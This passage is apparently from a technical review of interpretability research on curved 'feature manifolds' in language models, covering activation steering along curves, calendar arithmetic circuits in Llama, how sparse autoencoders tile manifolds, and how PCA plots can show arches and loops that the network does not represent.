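Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, encountered the same problem on the same four tasks. They trained a small network to predict how much the model's outputs would differ between any two activations, and used its predictions to choose paths. Unlike fitting a curve, their method doesn't require labelling each prompt or deciding beforehand that weekdays form a loop. Its paths stayed closer to natural outputs than both the fitted curve and the straight line for weekdays and months,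 but not for letters and ages. However, the new method replaced the whole activation while the other two replaced 64 components, and the researchers warn that such results are not directly comparable.

The straight and curved paths also end at the same place, so the curve doesn't help someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday". It matters only for the values along the way. A path of three straight segments, from Monday's average to Tuesday's, then to Wednesday's and Thursday's, would also pass through the days in order, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not test one. Their results therefore show that the averages are in a meaningful order and that leaving their neighbourhood does harm, but not that the model needs a smooth curve between them. Oozeer and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since their data consist of a few hundred distinct facts,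 with only 49 for weekdays, each paraphrased about 21 times.

To test the effect of curvature itself, researchers could compare moving activations along the smooth curve with moving them along straight segments between neighbouring values, replacing the same dimensions on every path. This would work best for a concept with many values, such as age, because they could leave some values out when fitting the curve and check whether the model produces them when the activation passes their positions.

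### Grids and a simulated car

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the comparison to surfaces. They used the same kind of word grid as Lepori and colleagues, with 5 × 5 cells and sequences of 2,048 words, and fitted a curved sheet through the average activation for each cell. Moving an activation along one coordinate of the sheet changed which column the model's predictions matched and left the row almost unchanged, while moving along the other coordinate changed the row. Moving in a straight line again made the predictions jump between cells. Llama learned this layout from the prompt alone, so the result cannot depend on familiar facts about calendars.

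They also made the comparison in the small model of a car in a valley. Here both paths ran through the full 64-dimensional activation space, so moving along either one replaced the same amount of the activation. In the predicted images, following the string of activations moved the car smoothly uphill. On the straight path, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination.

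These images are better evidence than the accompanying statistics. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the behaviour manifold, but this was partly because of how the researchers defined "behaviour" in this case. They used a set of probabilities calculated from the activation's distance to points on the curve.

### Estimates of a mean and a spread

Unlike the day of the week, the average of a set of numbers can vary continuously. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, each list drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the model's activations formed a smooth curve. When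 the standard deviation varied from 20 to 200 and the mean stayed at 500, they formed another smooth curve, roughly at right angles to the first.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to raise the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 without changing σ. Moving the last-layer activations in a straight line towards the average for 700 raised the mean but also made the predicted distribution much wider. Moving them along a curve fitted through the averages raised the mean and kept the width close to 100.

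The task itself does not require a curve. For a normal distribution, the log-probability of a number x is

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + a term that is the same for every x

With σ fixed, this changes in a straight line as μ grows, so a model could in principle shift the mean almost exactly by moving its final activations in one direction. The widening shows that Llama's activations are not organised this way.

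In a second method, Sarfati and colleagues used linear probes instead of average activations, training them to recognise each of nine means between 300 and 700. A probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked well only for nearby means, so no single direction covered the whole range. Steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 again distorted the distribution. Steering with a direction that changed gradually from one probe to the next preserved the distribution's width, but only for means from about 300 to 500.

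A researcher who independently repeated the study found the same curves and the same advantage for steering along them, but two details differed. Sarfati and colleagues had reported that a probe for an intermediate mean could be closely approximated from its neighbours, but the match was much weaker in the repetition, even with their code. They had also found that the probes needed fewer dimensions in the last layer than in the one before, but this drop disappeared with a different training algorithm for the probes. Neither difference affects the steering results.

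In the same study, the model's estimate of the mean adapted quickly when the mean of the numbers in the list suddenly switched from 300 to 700. Its estimate of the standard deviation, however, rose and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The model's path from 300 to 700 therefore left the curve for σ = 100 and passed through wider distributions. Widening is a reasonable response to conflicting data, so whether a path counts as natural depends on the change a researcher wants to imitate.

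Sarfati and colleagues also tested the proposal that activations are sums of points from separate manifolds. If the mean and the spread had separate manifolds, the activation for a mean of 600 and a spread of 150 should equal a common starting point plus one shift for the mean and another for the spread. They predicted activations this way from the two curves, but the predictions did not match the real activations. In the repetition, the errors were small near the point where the curves cross and grew with distance from it. The mean and the spread seem to form a single curved surface, at least in this model.

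### Month arithmetic without the circle of months

All of these interventions changed the model's final answer or prediction. Feucht and colleagues examined the steps before the answer, using questions about months, weekdays and 24-hour times alongside ordinary sums. They found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8.

Llama's mistakes already suggest that it does not add months by rotating around a circle, since rotation would make four months after November no harder to compute than four months after January. For offsets of up to 12 months, it correctly answered all 66 questions whose answer falls in the same year, but only about two thirds of the 78 whose answer falls in the next year.

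Feucht and colleagues searched for small subspaces, of at most 16 dimensions, whose contents they could swap between questions to locate the calculation. Swapping one subspace at the final token before the MLP of layer 18 changed the model's answer to match the new starting month, weekday or hour in 93% to 99% of tests. After this MLP, swapping the inputs no longer worked well, but swapping the answer did. The model therefore combines its two inputs in this MLP. Yet the researchers could not reliably detect a circle of answers at the final token until layers 22 to 25.

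They next copied activations between different kinds of question. When they copied the contents of the subspace from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model answered "February". Copying from months questions into ordinary sums produced the intermediate total in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high (Llama sometimes produced 114 instead of 14). Totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but they produced different numbers when copied into a sum, which could not have happened if the subspace held only a position on a circle of 12 months.

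The total lies on several circles, one for each period. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a position. Feucht and colleagues found these circles with probes trained only on ordinary sums, then used the circles to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. For instance, changing the total from 7 to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. On average the answers followed the new total, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and the answers to some prompts hardly changed. Other information in the activation must also affect the answer.

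Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy after switching off these neurons, and again after switching off all the others in that MLP:

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
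| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |

Each neuron responds periodically to the total and contributes to the circle that has the same period. Two of the neurons distinguish odd totals from even ones. Switching off only those two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, so the circle with period two helps to separate nearby values, as ripples do on other manifolds.

The account fits weekdays less well. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from weekday questions into sums, the results were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. Steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. They cannot explain how Llama numbers the days, although the effect of the 28 neurons shows that it uses the same mechanism. They studied only one model, and only questions that involve counting forwards.

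### What the calendar circles are for

The calendar circles still carry information that the model needs. At the token for the starting month, the circle identifies the month, which Llama then converts into a number. The earlier weekday interventions fit this account. Moving Monday's point to Thursday's position changes the number that enters the sum, so the answer changes accordingly, even though the model doesn't compute it by rotating around the circle. Replacing the contents of a subspace tests whether the model needs the information there, but gives little evidence about whether it uses the shape in which that information is stored.

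Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the circle of answers in layer 28, ten layers after Llama computes the sum, because they wanted the answer to be complete. Their results therefore concern how Llama turns a finished answer into probabilities, and do not conflict with those of Feucht and colleagues. A circle near the output can still affect behaviour by giving some of a day's or month's probability to its neighbours.

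*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (2026) gives similar evidence from SmolLM3, a 36-layer model. The study fitted linear maps that shift an activation by one, two or three days. Applying them before layer 22 did not change the model's answer. Applying them in later layers could change the answer to other days of the week, but the study describes the maps as a summary and "not the model's own mechanism".

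The circle of months might still help Llama convert 14 into February, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse. It might also help with other questions, such as how many months separate July from September, which distance around the circle would answer directly. The circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 have a clear role in the calculation, so Llama does compute with curved representations, but the ones it uses for month arithmetic represent numbers rather than months.

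## What sparse autoencoders do to a manifold

Where activations form a curve, a sparse autoencoder often learns many dictionary features that each cover one stretch of it, like the ten count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The network might have many discrete features there, or the dictionary might have split one continuous feature into pieces. One way to find out is to study how dictionaries represent known shapes.

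### Two ways to rebuild a circle

Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1. Because a dictionary feature's strength cannot be negative, reconstructing every point takes at least three directions, such as unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each point on the circle is then exactly a weighted sum of the two directions on either side of it. For example, the point at 60 degrees is the sum of the directions at 0 and 120 degrees, each with a strength of 1.

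If only one feature can be active at a time, no finite dictionary is exact. With N evenly spaced directions, a point at an angle δ from the nearest one has a squared error of sin²δ. The average over the whole circle is

mean squared error = ½ − (N/4π) sin(2π/N)

The error is 3.2% of the squared radius for N = 10 and 0.03% for N = 100, so using ten times as many directions reduces it about a hundredfold.

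Real dictionaries can use the exact solution with three directions, but the penalty on total strength that Dalili and Mahdavi studied is high for this solution. With three directions, the total strength needed is 1.65 on average. With ten, a sum of the two nearest directions is still exact and needs only 1.03, and with 100 it needs 1.0003. Adding directions therefore keeps reducing the penalty, but by less and less.

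### When one manifold absorbs the dictionary

Each feature that a dictionary spends on a common circle is unavailable for a rarer concept. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked how bad this could get. They treated training as a problem of allocating N dictionary features among the network's own features. Suppose the network's feature i occurs in a share pᵢ of inputs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when nᵢ dictionary features describe it. Training then minimises

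Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where the nᵢ add up to N

If the network's feature is discrete, one dictionary feature describes it fully and a second adds nothing. A dictionary trained on discrete features alone would simply learn the N most common ones. On a manifold, the loss may instead fall gradually, in proportion to n^(−β). Michaud and colleagues assume that this holds for every feature and that frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+α)). The result depends on which exponent is larger:

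- If α < β, the number of distinct features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β < α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and common manifolds absorb a growing share of the dictionary.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. Even one manifold can cause a shortfall. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were discrete, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million of the network's features.

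To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on single artificial manifolds. On spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 dictionary features, with β around 0.05. In a second set of tests, the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if the feature varied in strength. The loss then stopped improving at about two dictionary features per dimension, which is enough for a positive and a negative direction along each axis. They think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice, because feature strength does vary in real networks.

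These autoencoders probably plateau early because of how they switch features on. A feature fires when the activation extends far enough along the feature's direction. With a threshold of 0.95, a feature fires only for points within 18 degrees of its direction at radius 1, but for points within 62 degrees at radius 2, and it never fires at radius 0.5. Narrow tiles therefore work at only one radius. Both kinds of autoencoder in these tests use thresholds. The plateau may not apply to a TopK autoencoder, which avoids this problem by keeping the k strongest features whatever their absolute strength.

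The evidence on α is weaker. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, the frequency of dictionary features fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. Michaud and colleagues infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula gives the slope as −(1 + α), so α would be negative, which would favour the harmless case. Both readings assume that each dictionary feature matches one feature of the network, which is itself in doubt.

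They also looked for tiling directly. Features that densely tile a curve should point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbours, but few features in Gemma Scope did. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the dictionary they examined closely, those neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many more features in a dictionary for InceptionV1 had very close neighbours, though some of these may be duplicates.

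This check detects dense tilings of simple curves well. On a flat circle, neighbours reach a similarity of 0.97 once there are about 25 tiles. It would miss a circle with only a dozen tiles. It would also miss the manifolds that could absorb the most features, because 10,000 directions on a sphere in six or more dimensions can all be over 20 degrees apart. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries have the problem.

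### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues studied how a dictionary divides up a single manifold. They say that a dictionary captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features, no larger than the manifold's number of extrinsic dimensions, can rebuild every point on it. A dictionary that uses more features tiles the manifold, either by shattering or by dilution. In shattering, different stretches of the manifold activate almost entirely different features. In dilution, several features are active at each point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group can rebuild the whole manifold. For example, a circle would be diluted if the dictionary used 40 features for it, with eight active at any point.

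They prove that capture follows from three conditions on a manifold that spans k dimensions:

- The dictionary contains k features whose directions span exactly those dimensions.
- No two directions in the dictionary have a similarity above some μ smaller than 1/(2k − 1).
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is small.

The theorem shows that capture is possible but gives little reason to expect it. Its first condition requires a suitable group to exist already, which is much of the conclusion. The second is strict, with a limit of 1/3 for a flat circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions, like Haiku's character count. This limit applies to the whole dictionary, so two neighbouring tiles on some other manifold would violate it. The theorem also concerns an idealised search for the best strengths, which may be negative, not the trained encoder. With positive strengths alone,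 even a circle centred on the origin needs three directions instead of two.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data with eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed six versions of each type at random in 128 dimensions, and each data point was a sum of points from four of the 48 manifolds. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 512 features, of which between 3 and 25 could be active at once.

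Capture was best when about four features could be active. With fewer, the dictionary shattered the manifolds, and with more it diluted them. This peak is puzzling because the manifolds span between two and three dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about ten active features. The best score at four therefore cannot mean that the dictionary reconstructed everything compactly. The test was also easier than a real network would be, because all 48 manifolds together span at most 126 dimensions and could have fitted into the space without overlapping.

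### Years, colours and weekdays in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues studied a real network, using layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and nine concepts, including colour, temperature, age, weekdays, years and political bias. They first tested whether the model's output follows the geometry of its activations. They averaged the activations for successive ranges of a concept, such as temperature, and moved an activation in a straight line from each average to the next. After a sentence about the temperature outside, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and in a sensible order.

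Wurgaft and colleagues did not include this kind of path in their comparison. The path's success suggests that passing near each neighbouring value in turn matters more than following a smooth curve between them. A smooth change in probabilities is itself weak evidence of continuity, since small changes to an activation usually cause small changes in probabilities.

Bhalla and colleagues next trained dictionaries of five designs on 500 million tokens. The designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features:

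| Design | How it limits active features |
|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises their total strength |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature |
| TopK | Keeps the k strongest for each token |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the strongest across a batch of tokens |
| Matryoshka | As BatchTopK, with smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones |

For each concept, Bhalla and colleagues added dictionary features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. If a dictionary had captured the manifold, the explained variance would have levelled off once there were as many features as dimensions that the manifold spans. On average it kept rising well beyond that point, so they conclude that current dictionaries dilute manifolds.

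Some of the extra features may have nothing to do with the manifold. The researchers knew exactly what each manifold contributed to a data point in the artificial data, but not in Llama, where the prompts also differed in other ways. The prompts about weekdays, for instance, mentioned various times of day, which need their own features.

The tuning curves for years were mixed. Some features were active for particular decades, while in most dictionaries others responded to the last digit and were active every ten years. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits a year such as 1987 into two tokens, "198" and "7", and the activations came from the last token, so a feature for the digit 7 may represent that token rather than a position in time. Features like these identify a year by the combination of its decade and last digit, rather than by covering overlapping ranges of years.

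### Reassembling the pieces

If a dictionary has spread a manifold over many features, researchers must work out which ones belong together. Under capture, the features of a manifold are always active together, and under shattering they almost never are. Bhalla and colleagues look for both patterns with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They set sₐ to 1 if feature a is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit

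p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ab sₐs_b + Σ hₐsₐ )

The first sum is over all pairs of features. hₐ accounts for how often feature a is active, and the coupling J_ab describes the direct relationship between a and b. If a and b occur together only because each tends to occur with a third feature, J_ab is zero. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. The method groups features with strong couplings of either sign, then checks that each group's activity has few dimensions.

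They compared this with four other measures on the three most important features for each of three concepts: colour, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings separated the concepts clearly, while the similarity of decoder directions did not. However, the test covered only nine features, and simply measuring how often one feature is active when another is worked about as well as the Ising couplings. The test therefore supports grouping features by joint activity but gives little reason to prefer the Ising model.

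A search using these couplings found the unexpected group for measurement error in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues describe the group as a manifold of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to limited knowledge. Their evidence is the geometry of the activations and the texts at different positions on the manifold. Moving activations along the manifold, as they did for temperature, would test whether Llama uses it when expressing doubt.

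They say the method is least reliable under dilution, which is what they found in Llama. Mixed couplings blur the boundaries between groups, and they call such searches "a workaround, not a solution".

### Unstable features and weak steering

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds also explain why sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different features, and why steering with a single feature often works poorly.

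The proposed explanation for the instability is that a curve has many equally good tilings, which is why the directions varied with the random seed on the artificial circle of Engels and colleagues. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their Llama dictionaries, the decoder directions matched poorly, but feature activity matched well on inputs from a single manifold. However, any dictionary that reconstructs those inputs accurately has to preserve their arrangement, so we would expect this agreement whatever caused the instability.

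*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* counts two features as the same if their directions have a similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. It takes this threshold from an earlier study of unstable dictionaries. If two dictionaries each tile a circle with ten directions, every direction in one is within 18 degrees of a direction in the other, so all of them would count as matches. Fine tilings of simple curves therefore also cannot explain instability measured this way. Compact solutions could, since two sets of three directions can be 60 degrees apart.

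*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers the rival explanation that a dictionary with too few features learns the most common ones correctly and merges others into blends, which vary with the training data. In a dictionary of about 4,000 features, one responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films, while the largest dictionary had separate features for the two. When dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched, and common features matched more often than rare ones. In one case, a broad feature had seemed to split as dictionaries grew, but it no longer did so when the smaller dictionaries could have more features active at once.

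These results come from embedding models, not from Llama's internal layers, but they show that instability and splitting can occur for reasons unrelated to curvature. If manifolds cause the instability, it should be concentrated among features for continuous concepts such as dates and colours, whereas if limited size causes it, it should be concentrated among rare features of any kind. The effect of frequency fits the second prediction, though manifolds could also contribute.

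The geometric argument about steering is sound but limited. Suppose an activation lies at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher adds the direction for 90 degrees. With a strength of 1, the result points to 45 degrees and has a length of 1.41. With a strength of 5, it points to 79 degrees but is about five times as long as a normal activation. Adding one feature does not remove the old value, so the activation leaves the circle before it reaches the new value.

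But curvature cannot fully explain why sparse autoencoders steer poorly. Bhalla and colleagues cite a comparison in which simple baselines steered better, and some of those baselines also add a single fixed direction. If curvature were the main obstacle, those baselines should have failed too. A poor choice of direction is a simpler explanation in such cases, because a feature that detects a concept well may not point in the direction that most affects the output. A fairer test of the geometric argument would compare steering with single features to steering with whole groups, for both continuous and yes-or-no concepts. If the argument is right, groups should have a clear advantage only for the continuous concepts.

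### Dictionaries built for manifolds

Another approach is to design dictionaries whose basic units can represent a whole manifold. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) replaces ordinary features with units that multiply two projections of the activation. The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates instead of the coordinates. Combinations of these units can respond to curved regions, and researchers can find the dimensions involved from the weights alone.

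Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of Qwen3-0.6B, combined units that interacted strongly, and projected activations onto the three most important dimensions of each combination. Judging the plots by eye, they found some nonlinear structure in roughly half of about 50 candidates, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. The rest looked like one or a few straight directions.

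In their 2026 follow-up, Dooms and colleagues had the autoencoder learn the combinations during training, which improved reconstruction in Qwen 3.5 compared with uncombined units. Individual units remained unstable, with only 15% to 50% of their content agreeing between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. The overall spaces the units described agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. A unit that responds equally to every point on a circle shows that the circle is active but not where on it the activation lies, so researchers have to read the position from the activation itself. Neither study tested how changing these units affects the model's behaviour.

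Block-sparse featurizers, which found the loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1, group directions into blocks and keep only the few blocks with the greatest overall strength. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a colour circle that can switch on as a unit. The block's strength then shows how strongly colour is present, and the coordinates inside the block show which colour it is.

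*Structuring Sparsity* tested three versions on artificial sums of manifolds. The score is the share of each manifold's variance that the best-matching unit recovered:

| Type of dictionary | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |

SMixAE and MFA are two other recent designs with multidimensional units. MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, assumes that each activation belongs to one region of the space, but these data were sums of several manifolds. Adding its regions instead of averaging them raised its score to 0.88. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related limit for dictionaries that average stored example points. Each example represents a whole combination, such as a particular arc on a furry patch, so no subset of the examples describes the arc alone.

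The test favours block-sparse featurizers because its data follow the formula these featurizers assume. It also scores one unit at a time, so it penalises an ordinary autoencoder for spreading a manifold over several features, even if those features together reconstruct it well.

On the vision model DINOv3, where the true features are unknown, *Structuring Sparsity* compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because the description lists fewer active units. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, while choosing 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes 239. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, but separate features that often occur together could also produce this result.

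A block that can represent a manifold will not necessarily learn one. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points this out and uses information about objects in images to guide the learning.

### Tiled circles and tiled clusters

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on a circle, and the autoencoders learned separate features for separate arcs even though the data were continuous. Discrete dictionary features therefore don't show that the network's own representation is discrete.

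An orderly set of tiles does not show that the code is continuous either. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon would also produce seven features, one per cluster, with neighbouring features pointing in similar directions. The weekday features in Llama 3.1 8B could be an example. Bhalla and colleagues present them as tiles on a manifold, each selective for one day, but Gupta and colleagues found that the days in the same model form seven clusters separated by empty space.

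Training larger dictionaries does not reliably distinguish a continuous curve, where we might expect the number of tiles to keep growing, from seven clusters, where we might expect it to stop at seven. The number can also stop growing on a continuous manifold, as it did when the radius varied, and it can keep growing for discrete clusters if each contains smaller differences, such as the difference between Monday in a diary and Monday in a timetable.

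Blocks have the same limitation, since a block that spans a plane fits seven clusters in that plane as well as it fits a circle. To tell clusters from a circle, researchers have to look for gaps among the activations themselves, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays.

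## How a plot can suggest a manifold that the network does not have

Researchers usually plot activations along two or three principal components. Such a plot can show a smooth, orderly curve even when the network represents something much simpler.

### Arches from fading similarity

Suppose a model's activations for 1900 and 1950 are 1 unit apart, and its activations for 1950 and 2000 are also 1 unit apart. The activations for 1900 and 2000 are only 1.2 units apart, because the model represents all distant years as about equally different. The three points form a triangle, since the ends of a straight line would be 2 units apart. A longer sequence with the same property forms an arch.

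Statisticians call this the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) explained it in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* using votes in the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of 401 members disagreed over 669 votes and compressed the larger differences. They then plotted the members with multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that places points so that the distances between them match a given table. In the resulting plot, each party formed its own arch.

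To explain the arches, they analysed an idealised party whose members sit at even intervals along a line from 0 to 1, with a similarity that falls exponentially with distance. The member at position x has two leading coordinates, roughly proportional to

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

Plotting the cosine against the sine gives a horseshoe like the one predicted for years. Each member has only one political position in this model, so the vertical axis does not represent a second position.

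A real gradient can underlie an arch like this. The order of the House members along the arches mostly agreed with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group. But the arch orders members by how similarly they vote, and members with the same rating can vote differently. The Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht both had a rating of 15% but were 125 places apart. Each had taken the liberal side in 3 of the 20 rated votes, but never in the same one.

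The exact shape of the arch carries little information, because it depends mainly on how quickly similarity fades. Karkada and colleagues' formulas for a sequence of years give the same two waves if co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over the whole range. Any similarity that depends only on angle likewise produces the harmonics that Storan and colleagues found on the celestial sphere. Activations with these distances do lie on a bent curve, so the bend is not an artifact of PCA. But the bend does not show that the vertical axis represents a second quantity, or that the network bends the line for a purpose.

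Even a random walk in many dimensions forms an arch when plotted with PCA. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) applied PCA to a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first component followed half a cycle of a cosine, and the second followed a full cycle. Since cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola. In a long walk, these two components account for about 76% of the variance. Activations for successive tokens in a long document could form a similar arch if the topic drifts, even in a model that does not track position.

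### Loops from smooth responses

Smooth responses can also produce closed loops, which look like better evidence than arches because their ends have to meet. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn showed that PCA produces waves from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same form but start at different times. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording compare this to a filter that keeps only low frequencies. Many different datasets have similar principal components, just as many different signals look alike after such filtering.

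*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a simple case. All neurons respond over time with the same bump z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and a small shift τᵢ:

yᵢ(t) = aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

Without the shifts, the activity would move out and back along a single line. The shifts add a second component that follows the slope of the bump, which is positive before the peak and negative after it. Plotting the two components against each other gives a loop that starts and ends near the origin, although nothing in the signal is cyclic.

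In neuroscience, the shifts can arise because researchers combine neurons recorded in different sessions. They can record all the units of an artificial network at once, so any shifts between units are real, but the loop would be just as misleading. If all the relevant units in a layer responded most to ages around 30, with slightly different peaks, the points for newborns and 90-year-olds would meet on the loop because neither age activates the units.

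To guard against such errors, researchers can generate artificial data in which similarity fades in the same way but which has no other structure, apply PCA to it, and interpret only what differs between the two plots. The kinks at the world wars in the curve of years are one such difference. If the plot shows a loop, researchers can also check whether the activations at its two ends have more in common than being weak.

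### A few values in the right order

The seven days of the week can appear around a circle in 6!/2 = 360 orders, if we ignore the starting day and the direction. The twelve months have 11!/2, or about 20 million. The four seasons have only three, so they could easily appear in the correct order by chance.

Searching through many plots also weakens the evidence from weekdays. Plotting every pair of the top five components in each layer of a 32-layer model gives 320 plots. If the plots were independent and the order in each was random, there would be a 59% chance that at least one showed the weekdays in order. For months, the chance would be about 1 in 62,000, so the calendar order of the months is not a coincidence.

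Finding values in the right order on a plot supports only the claim that neighbouring values lie near each other, since separate clusters can also be in order, as the weekdays are in Llama 3.1 8B. To test continuity, researchers need a concept with many closely spaced values, such as temperature or time of day. They also have to watch for gaps caused by how numbers are written, since neighbours such as 1999 and 2000 can share no digits.

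Researchers can also fit the curve without some of the values, then check whether the activations for those values fall where the curve predicts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich similarly predicted each star or constellation from a fit to the others. Their test shows that the arrangement extends to objects outside the fit, but with only 188 objects it cannot establish continuity.

The missing stretch has to be wide enough to tell a curve from a simple blend of the values on either side. On a circle, the midpoint of a straight line between two points 10 degrees apart lies inside the circle by only 0.4% of the radius, which scatter would easily hide. For points 90 degrees apart, the midpoint lies inside by 29% of the radius.

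### Averages that resemble no single activation

Many of the clearest plots show one average activation per value. Suppose each value lies on a circle of radius 1, and the rest of the sentence adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 1,000 other dimensions. A typical activation is then about 3.2 units from the circle. The average of 1,000 activations for the same value is only about 0.1 units away, so a plot of the averages looks clean.

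This kind of scatter is no evidence against a manifold, because other features in the sentence would cause it. Averaging is a bigger problem when it hides separate clusters. Imagine a model that sorts songs only into early, middle and late, with activations at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). As the release year advances, t rises from 0 to 1, and the model sorts a share (1 − t)² of songs as early, 2t(1 − t) as middle and t² as late. The average activation for each year is

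(2t − 1, 2t(1 − t))

The averages form a smooth arch with the years in order, but every activation is in one of the three clusters. At t = ½, the average is (0, 0.5), where there are no activations. Averages for years left out of the fit would also fall on the arch, so testing on those years does not reveal the error if researchers check only averages.

Bassi and Tomar acknowledge this limit in their study of bracket depth and other ordered quantities, writing that a one-dimensional arrangement of averages is "necessary but not sufficient" for single activations to lie near a one-dimensional manifold. The remedy is to plot single activations and look for gaps, ideally choosing the axes from one half of the data and plotting the other half.

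### Choosing concepts and prompts

The examples in a study are rarely a random sample. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that can vary continuously, wrote a sentence template for each, and filled in different values. Since the sentences differed in little else, the chosen concept was bound to dominate the leading components. This is a sensible way to study the shape of a known concept, but it can't show that manifolds are "ubiquitous" in language models, as they claim.

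Researchers also choose the wording, the token, the layer and the components to plot. Each choice can be reasonable, but together they favor attractive shapes, especially if researchers don't report the failures. Kumar and colleagues reported every combination they tried. If they had reported only the 46 that passed all their tests, they would have had enough convincing plots to fill a paper.

Researchers can reduce this bias by fixing these choices before seeing the results, or by making them on some concepts and reporting results for others. They could also put unordered values, such as foods, into the same templates. If foods also formed smooth curves, the curves for ages or temperatures would be weaker evidence of a manifold.

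### Testing the assumption statistically

A statistical test can replace judgement by eye. Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested the token embeddings of four language models in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025). For each token, they counted how many others lay within a distance r. On a smooth surface of d dimensions, this count grows in proportion to r^d, so doubling r doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. A plot of log count against log r is then a straight line with slope d, and a significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold.

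Between 33 and 68 tokens per model failed the test, or about one in a thousand. Many of them were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. The estimated dimension also varied widely, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In Mistral 7B, the estimate at small distances was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

Robinson and colleagues also used a more permissive test, which allows the dimension to fall as r grows, as it would for noisy points around a curve. At most 19 tokens failed it in GPT-2, and none did in Pythia 6.9B. Passing either test is not evidence for a manifold, and a sharply curved manifold could fail both.

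These results provide little evidence about feature manifolds, because the test covers all tokens together rather than the values of one concept. If activations are sums of points from several manifolds, their dimension should vary. In the earlier toy space with arcs and fur, activations for an arc alone fill two dimensions, because an arc has an angle and a strength. Activations for fur alone fill one, because fur has only a strength, and those for an arc on a furry patch fill three. The whole set is therefore not a manifold, even though the arc's angles form a perfect circle.

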